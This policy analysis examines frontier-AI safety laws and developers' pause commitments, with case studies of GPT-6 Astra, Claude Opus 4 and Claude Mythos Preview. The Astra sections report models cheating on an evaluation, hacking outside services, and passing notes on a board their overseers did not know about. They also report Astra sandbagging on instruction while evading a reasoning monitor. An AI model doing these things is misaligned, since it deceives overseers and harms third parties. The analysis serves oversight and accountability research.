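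| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies that sign the code go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable | Send them to the European Commission within five business days | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains one outright ban. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a developer can comply with the ban even if its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. An earlier text of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same ban.

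Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but at first developers only have to file disclosures. Even in 2028 the auditor cannot stop a release, though an audit could give the state's attorney general the evidence for a suit.

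The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. The code calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead with development, release or use. METR (2025) built this rule into a sample framework, in which a developer reduces an unacceptable risk and then assesses it again.

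This is the closest any of the four laws comes to a general pause clause, but the developer sets the thresholds. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined. The European Commission can still restrict the sale of a model whose developer has not signed, or have it withdrawn from the market, because those powers come from the Act itself. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2, 2026.

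### Changing the framework to avoid a violation

The three state laws give a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework. Heron's developer could loosen its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. It would have to give a justification, but none of the laws authorizes anyone to reject a poor one.

A developer that releases a model in breach of its framework has broken the law, even if it loosens the framework the next day. An attorney general would therefore want dated records of who approved the change. To prevent developers from loosening the framework just before a release, a legislature could provide that a looser term takes effect only some months after publication and never applies to a model already in training.

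### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 twice. In February 2026 it argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI thought those safeguards were necessary only for a model that had High cyber capability and could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The California attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state laws.

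OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but in September the Midas Project accused it of not doing so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle than the February dispute, which depends on how a court would read an unclear sentence, because anyone can check whether OpenAI has published a document.

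Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the caption of his complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Midas Project's accusations have therefore not yet led to a test of whether a court would enforce a developer's framework under SB 53.

Private groups might still be able to sue in California. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, but California does not. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed private plaintiffs to use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of a federal statute that they could not enforce directly. An advocacy group that had lost money might use the same law to seek an injunction against a developer that broke its framework. The developer would reply that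 the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and it is hard to predict who would win.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, they can tell the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates. This protection covers disclosing some test results that a confidentiality agreement might otherwise keep secret, but it does not cover disclosure to the press.

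### Separate documents for the law

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its "frontier AI framework", but the developer can write a separate document to serve as that framework and leave its best-known promises out of it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written such a document.

OpenAI published its version on May 28, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the one it designates as its framework under SB 53. Only some of the pause clause carried over:

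| Term | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is too high | Yes | Yes |
| Halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards | Yes | No |
| Relax safeguards if a rival is careless | Yes, under three tests | No |

The legal document says that a model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. This is a pause clause for release, and it does not depend on what competitors do. For development, OpenAI says only that a model whose risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". It does not say that work must stop if the risk is unacceptable, though one could infer this. For a model like Heron, a promise about training would have been more useful than one about release.

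The same document is also OpenAI's public summary of the framework it keeps for European regulators. The Commission can read the full version, which may contain stricter rules that are not public.

Anthropic announced that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". The announcement lists risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response as parts of the framework, but does not mention a pause. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic again leaves SB 53's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic therefore treats even the RSP's competitor conditions as voluntary.

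Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their transparency practices. Two months later it openly withdrew its pause commitment, which SB 53 does not prevent companies from doing.

An attorney general might argue that a company cannot choose which of its promises SB 53 covers. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework and the RSP quite well. The companies would answer that the law requires them to publish and follow *a* framework, and that they have. Even if they are right and have no legal duty to follow their voluntary policies, SB 53 separately forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, including in those policies.

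Anyone judging a promise should first check which document it is in. To give a pause clause legal force in California, a drafter should put it word for word in the compliance framework.

### Models below the compute threshold

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer.

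If Kaplan counted the way the statutes do, most of the year's Claude models were not legally frontier models. SB 53 would then not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them or apply its compliance framework to them, although the company could do both voluntarily.

The statutes count the computing used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to an earlier model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10^25, is under the limit. If the developer later uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to build a new version from that model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered. Kaplan's figures would have to include all these stages to show that a model is exempt.

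The company can still be a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the limit. Most of its duties apply only to its frontier models, but the whistleblower protections also cover its other broadly capable models. An Anthropic safety employee could therefore be legally protected for reporting a catastrophic danger from a Claude model that is exempt from the framework rules.

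The problem will get worse if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Anthropic (2026) also recommended 10^25 in its proposal for federal legislation, and suggested that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

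### The size of the fine

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The smallest company covered by these laws has revenue of just over $500 million a year, so it takes in that amount in less than 18 hours. Anthropic would take it in about eight minutes at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

The fines are better compared with the cost of keeping the promise, such as the nearly $800 million that Anthropic might lose in a six-week delay. To match that sum in fines, California would have to prove almost 800 violations, and New York almost 270 at its higher rate for repeat violations. The statutes do not specify how to count violations when a developer releases one model in breach of its framework. If a court counted the release as a single violation, the fine would hardly affect the developer's decision to release.

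*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, shows that legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Even $10 million would have been small next to $800 million.

Two other laws allow much larger penalties. A 3% fine under the EU's law would be about $2 billion for a company with $67 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. California's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count every misleading communication separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation. An AI company that repeats a false safety claim in thousands of advertisements may therefore face larger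 penalties under this law than under SB 53.

Besides leading to a fine, a court's finding that a developer broke its safety framework could drive away staff and customers and support other lawsuits. But these effects depend on somebody bringing a case and winning it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

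The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. The auditors could still begin by checking whether each company has kept its published promises, which would be valuable if they also published their findings. A company that misses a deadline breaks a public commitment but does not violate a statute. But if it falsely announced that it had met the deadline, laws against deceptive statements could apply.

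### A power to block models

In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model if its risk was unacceptable. Qualified outsiders would first test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He compared AI models to airplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they can fly passengers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

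Under the options in Anthropic's accompanying proposal, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Other penalties would rise with a company's global revenue, which would fix the main weakness of the state fines.

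A government might use such a power to punish a company it dislikes or to protect a favorite. Anthropic's answers include making the agency go to court, with a faster procedure for emergencies, and letting it act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. Both would limit abuse, but the second would prevent the agency from acting if the evaluators missed a danger that its own experts could see. The proposed remedies also concern deployment, so they might not stop a company from training Heron or using it internally.

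A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was narrower. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. The company replied that the bill's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

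In November Amodei outlined broader legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of the whole field. The government could block risky training as well as releases, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

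Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the concern about smaller rivals by covering only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A rule that binds every company of that size would also remove the usual excuse for not pausing, which is that rivals would carry on, at least where those rivals are American.

These three proposals would treat Heron differently. Its developer has no strong argument that the model is safe, but nobody has shown that a catastrophe is about to happen. Under the leaked bill, the government would probably lose in court. Under the June proposal, it could act if an evaluator found a significant risk, but only against the model's deployment. Only the November outline would clearly let the government intervene during training.

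## Checking whether a clause changed a release

A developer can keep a pause clause perfectly and still release every model exactly as it would have done without one. Its models may never reach the trigger, or it may build the same safeguards anyway because its customers want them. Anyone judging whether a clause made a difference to a release can ask five questions:

1. **Did the model meet the trigger?** Compare the test results with the wording in force at the time, and check who interpreted them.
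2. **Did the developer do what it had promised?** Find out which activities stopped, on what dates, and which safeguards were working when they resumed.
3. **What did it cost?** The cost may be a later launch, lost customers, extra computing or staff time. Restraint that costs nothing may have changed nothing.
4. **Would it have happened anyway?** Look for other causes, such as an accident or a threatened law, and for companies that did the same without a clause.
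5. **Did the developer change the text first?** Compare the clause with its previous version, especially if the change came shortly before the release.

A clause can change a release without delaying it. If a developer expects a model to cross the clause's threshold in the spring and spends the winter building filters, it can launch on time with protections the model would otherwise have lacked. Outsiders therefore need to check the safeguards and access limits as well as the release date. The hardest question is whether the developer would have done the same without the clause, because nobody can observe that alternative release.

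### Biological safeguards in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on May 22, 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but its policy at the time required the safeguards once it could no longer rule this out. As promised, it added filters against requests for such weapons and strengthened the protection of the model's weights.

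The policy probably influenced these safeguards. In October 2024, seven months before the release, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3. It included access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterward, and quick fixes for jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse). So Anthropic was preparing for the threshold well before it had a model that might cross it. This fits Karnofsky's view that the company would not have blocked such requests so reliably without the policy. But OpenAI introduced similar biological safeguards two months after Anthropic. Either both frameworks worked, or both companies had another reason to act, such as fear of being blamed for an attack.

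There is little public evidence of what the safeguards cost Anthropic or whether they delayed the launch. But on May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic therefore no longer had to be able to stop a skilled engineer from stealing the weights for personal reasons.

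Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been one. If the company's security already met the old standard on May 13, the new footnote made no difference to the release. Otherwise, the footnote removed an obligation to improve security before releasing the model. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. It is reasonable to expect Anthropic to show that it met the old standard, since it chose the timing and has the evidence. The revision did not affect the filters, so there is a stronger case that the policy improved the filters than that it improved security.

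In June 2025, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools by itself, and treated the agent as its first model with High biological capability. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

More than a year later, it was still uncertain whether the trigger had been met. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a much stronger model, describes four tests of laboratory knowledge. The model passed OpenAI's threshold on three, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. It also said that laboratory studies could still change its conclusion that the model should count as High.

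OpenAI had also rewritten its framework three months before it released ChatGPT agent. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change did not affect biology, and the new text still required safeguards for a High model before release. The rewrite is less suspicious than Anthropic's because it came earlier and did not obviously make the biological safeguards easier to meet.

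### GPT-6 Astra by date

GPT-6 Astra is a harder test of a clause, because OpenAI had promised to restrict the development of a Critical model as well as its release. The company also published dated accounts of what it did. But it was dealing with a serious accident at the same time, which makes the effect of the clause hard to isolate.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that two of its models had been trying to cheat on an evaluation. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services. For months beforehand, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack.

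| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| Early August | OpenAI staff say at a security conference that the company is slowing its research to improve security |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, and says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
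| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model can qualify as Critical for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

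The strongest evidence in the system card comes from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal. They supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found previously unknown flaws in the core of a well-protected operating system, and within 12 hours had used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

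Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score is weaker evidence of Astra's ability than it seems, because the model may have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

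Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have argued from this evidence that Astra was not Critical, because its framework refers to "many" well-protected systems, its own experts had described success against a browser and an operating system, and Irregular had found a limit. Instead, OpenAI acted on August 7, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and confirmed the rating 25 days later. This suggests that OpenAI took the trigger seriously, although a Critical rating is also a way to advertise a powerful model.

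Some critics think OpenAI acted too late. In July, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models that attacked Hugging Face already appeared to be Critical, in which case OpenAI should have paused development then. The attack resembles one that a model plans from a broad goal, since the models found their own way into another company's systems while trying to do well on a test. It is less clear whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether the method was new. OpenAI had not confirmed by late July whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, and by mid-August it had not published a full technical account, so outsiders could not settle the question.

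### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, although its framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. On August 7 OpenAI paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet its new security rules. On August 18 a significant number of these activities were still paused, but some training and testing continued because it met the rules, according to OpenAI. The company moved safety research into new, more secure environments first.

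Whether OpenAI broke its promise by continuing some Astra training depends on when the duty to halt began and ended. If the duty began only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, the company never had to halt, because it had already described its safeguards. If the duty began with the suspicion on August 7, the answer depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards. That day, OpenAI published a list of security controls, including isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights. If that list was enough, the duty ended the day it began. Otherwise, OpenAI broke the literal wording of the promise.

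The framework's word is "halt", but OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). There is a good safety argument for slowing instead, since the danger came largely from where the work was running, and a complete halt would also have stopped the safety research. But a company that prefers a partial pause should promise one. An outsider can show that OpenAI departed from the ordinary meaning of "halt" but can hardly prove a breach, because the framework asks only for safeguards that OpenAI has "specified".

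Before it resumed the larger training run, OpenAI published some standards but not a complete Critical standard. On August 18, ten days before the restart, it described new requirements for research. Any work that ran code written by a model would need stronger isolation, and a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. Simulated attacks would test these barriers continuously.

On September 1, two days before the release, OpenAI said that safeguards for a model as capable as Astra had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems, and had to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI had already set response times for its own research on August 18. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and for the most serious alerts it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not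 rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Neither post gives a limit on how many attacks may succeed or how many harmful actions the monitoring may miss. Under the framework, staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, so OpenAI may have set such limits internally. Its leaders relied on a fuller internal report that the company withheld in part because some details would help attackers.

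In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any model became Critical. It did not update it, and when it confirmed Astra's rating on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 version. On September 28, after the release, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

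OpenAI therefore did not loosen the clause just before it applied, which is better than what Anthropic did with its security footnote. But OpenAI had no published standard for Critical models when it had to judge its first one, so outsiders could not compare the safeguards with a rule set in advance.

### Safeguards and limits on access

OpenAI had to guard against people who might misuse Astra and against harmful actions by Astra itself. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used other programs to scan conversations and block harmful answers, and monitored the model's actions and reasoning. It published these results among others:

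| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when attackers tried to trick it into harmful cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits system that testers had planted as a trap | 56% | 0% |
| Wrote a trial exploit for a user with ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Wrote a trial exploit for an approved security expert | 90% | 92% |
| Followed instructions about how to write its private reasoning, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |

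The first four rows are encouraging. The refusal test measured the model alone, so an attacker would also have to get past the other programs. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI says it then addressed.

The last row is concerning because OpenAI partly relies on reading a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and a model that can control what it writes there can hide more. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra hiding its abilities in this way.

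Astra concealed its abilities in these tests because OpenAI had told it to, and in other tests it respected security limits much better than its predecessor. Monitors that could also see its actions caught every attack on the planted system. The UK institute did not have time to finish testing how Astra's new abilities might help it evade monitoring during tasks. On September 9, six days after the release began, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable. OpenAI's leaders had already decided that the safeguards "sufficiently" minimized the risk. These weaknesses do not prove them wrong, but they show how much the decision depended on the company's own judgment of what was sufficient.

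OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations and said that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a program for people and organizations it has approved for defensive work. Members must turn on extra account security, and some limits still apply. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

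Outsiders can see these limits more easily than any other part of the release, but they are weak evidence that the Critical rating changed the release. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, yet in OpenAI's tests that model also wrote trial exploits for approved experts and almost never for ordinary users. The new rating may explain why OpenAI began with a smaller group, but OpenAI had already decided to keep advanced cyber help from most customers.

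### What the restraint cost

OpenAI said that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a total. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to pay for that investigation even if it had never promised to pause.

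The length of the delay is harder to establish, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. A White House official told Axios in August that the company planned to delay the release. Astra began to reach customers 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical. If Astra was otherwise ready to launch on August 7, the clause could have delayed it by almost four weeks. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish testing any new model.

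The large training run does not add to this estimate, because OpenAI was using it to build future versions of Astra. The run's restart on August 28 therefore did not produce the model that went on sale six days later. Holding the run back did delay work on the later versions.

### The clause, the accident and the government

OpenAI's restraint that summer consisted of several measures, and the evidence that the clause caused them varies:

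| What OpenAI did | Main cause in OpenAI's account | Likely effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Little or none |
| Held back the large run until August 28 | Both the attack and Astra's possible rating | Some, but hard to separate |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's possible rating | Substantial, although OpenAI was already tightening security |
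| Monitored all of Astra's use of tools | Astra's possible rating | Strong |
| Restricted advanced cyber help | Astra's abilities | Small, since GPT-5.6 Sol had similar limits |

The clause probably did not cause the two-week pause, which according to Forlini was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI said in its September post that it stopped the training after the attack to make its systems more secure. According to the system card, the first new controls also came before the finding about Astra. At the conference in early August, an OpenAI engineer said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so the slowdown had begun before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical.

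OpenAI gave reporters a somewhat different account. It said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the attack had shown how urgent it was to bring security up to the level of its models. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI already intended to improve its security and the attack made it do so sooner. Even then, the clause was not the main cause of the two-week pause.

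Altman gave another explanation. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also said that the company's unreleased models showed varying degrees of misalignment, meaning that they sometimes pursued goals their makers did not intend. The clause is triggered by what a model can do, whether or not the model is misaligned. If OpenAI was mainly worried about misalignment, it might have paused without the clause.

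The best evidence that the clause mattered is a less conspicuous change: OpenAI expanded its monitoring of Astra once it decided on August 7 that the model might be Critical. After the attack, OpenAI had required the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The August change extended it to everything else that Astra did with tools. The possible rating can explain why OpenAI added this requirement for one model on that date, which the attack cannot easily explain.

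Anthropic's conduct also suggests that an accident can lead a developer to pause even without a pause clause. Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment in February but still stopped some training after its own incidents. In mid-August, however, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic and OpenAI had different models and accidents, so we cannot tell from this comparison exactly how much difference OpenAI's clause made.

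There is less evidence that the government caused the pause. The White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, and the federal review of new models was voluntary too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. B360 Nepal reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, urging them to pause. This pressure may have made a public pause more attractive to OpenAI, but the company had started to slow its research before August 7, and nobody has produced an order or request that it do so.

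OpenAI also had to consider its staff and its competitors. Several senior safety employees had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without a pause. He also thought market pressure would affect how long the pause lasted. That pressure favored an early release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the Financial Times described the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

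It is also unclear who applied the clause, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in July and divided the work among other teams, an account OpenAI disputes. The restraint in August may mean that the new arrangement works, or that senior executives made the decision for other reasons.

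Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that this need not mean a fixed delay. Her argument is a fair reason not to dismiss a pause for being short. It also makes the missing Critical standard more important, because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI took enough time without knowing what it was trying to achieve.

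OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the launch date it had planned before August 7 and listing the Astra work it paused only because of the possible rating. If it had already planned to launch on September 3, the clause changed how OpenAI protected Astra but not when customers got it.

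## Judging restraint that no clause required

Developers have also held models back when no published rule required it. A binding promise would add little if they would do so whenever a model was dangerous, but it matters if they do so only when it suits them, because the promise would also apply when it doesn't.

### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but the Charter contained no rule about when to withhold or release a model.

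The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study the risks, and OpenAI could have stopped at any stage if a smaller version had caused harm. But by August, two recent computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology from spreading for long. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, because it was not selling the model. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when the model is valuable and the danger is serious.

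### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because Anthropic could have sold it. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would offer the model only to selected organizations, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage.

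Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, largely without human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach this level before long and wanted defenders to have a head start.

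The company's safety policy did not require any of this. Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the model's risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. None of those categories covers cyberattacks by the model's users.

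Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, disagreed about the footnote. Some thought the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, while others thought it was never meant to address that specific danger. The second reading is a more accurate description of the policy, but hardly a defense of it. A model like Mythos Preview could have triggered OpenAI's cyber thresholds, whereas Anthropic had to rely on its own judgment.

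Anthropic withheld the model from the public, but its own staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Some partners also had early access. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, argues that launch partners received the model well before April 7, when Anthropic published its analysis of the risks. The company's policy requires such an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If giving the model to partners counts as a release, Anthropic published the analysis later than its policy required, even though withholding the model from the public went beyond what the policy required.

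Anthropic was vague about what would end the restriction. In April it said it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not specify how well the safeguards had to work. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

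One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 came with safeguards to prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. Anthropic may have almost finished these safeguards by June 2, or it may have settled for less than it had planned. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic had never published a standard for the safeguards.

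The nine weeks between the announcement and Fable 5 were still useful. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, some of which they could fix before the public had a comparable model. But Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now the human work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws. A company with a long list of unrepaired flaws would have wanted to know in April that it had until June to fix them.

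### The measures of November 2026

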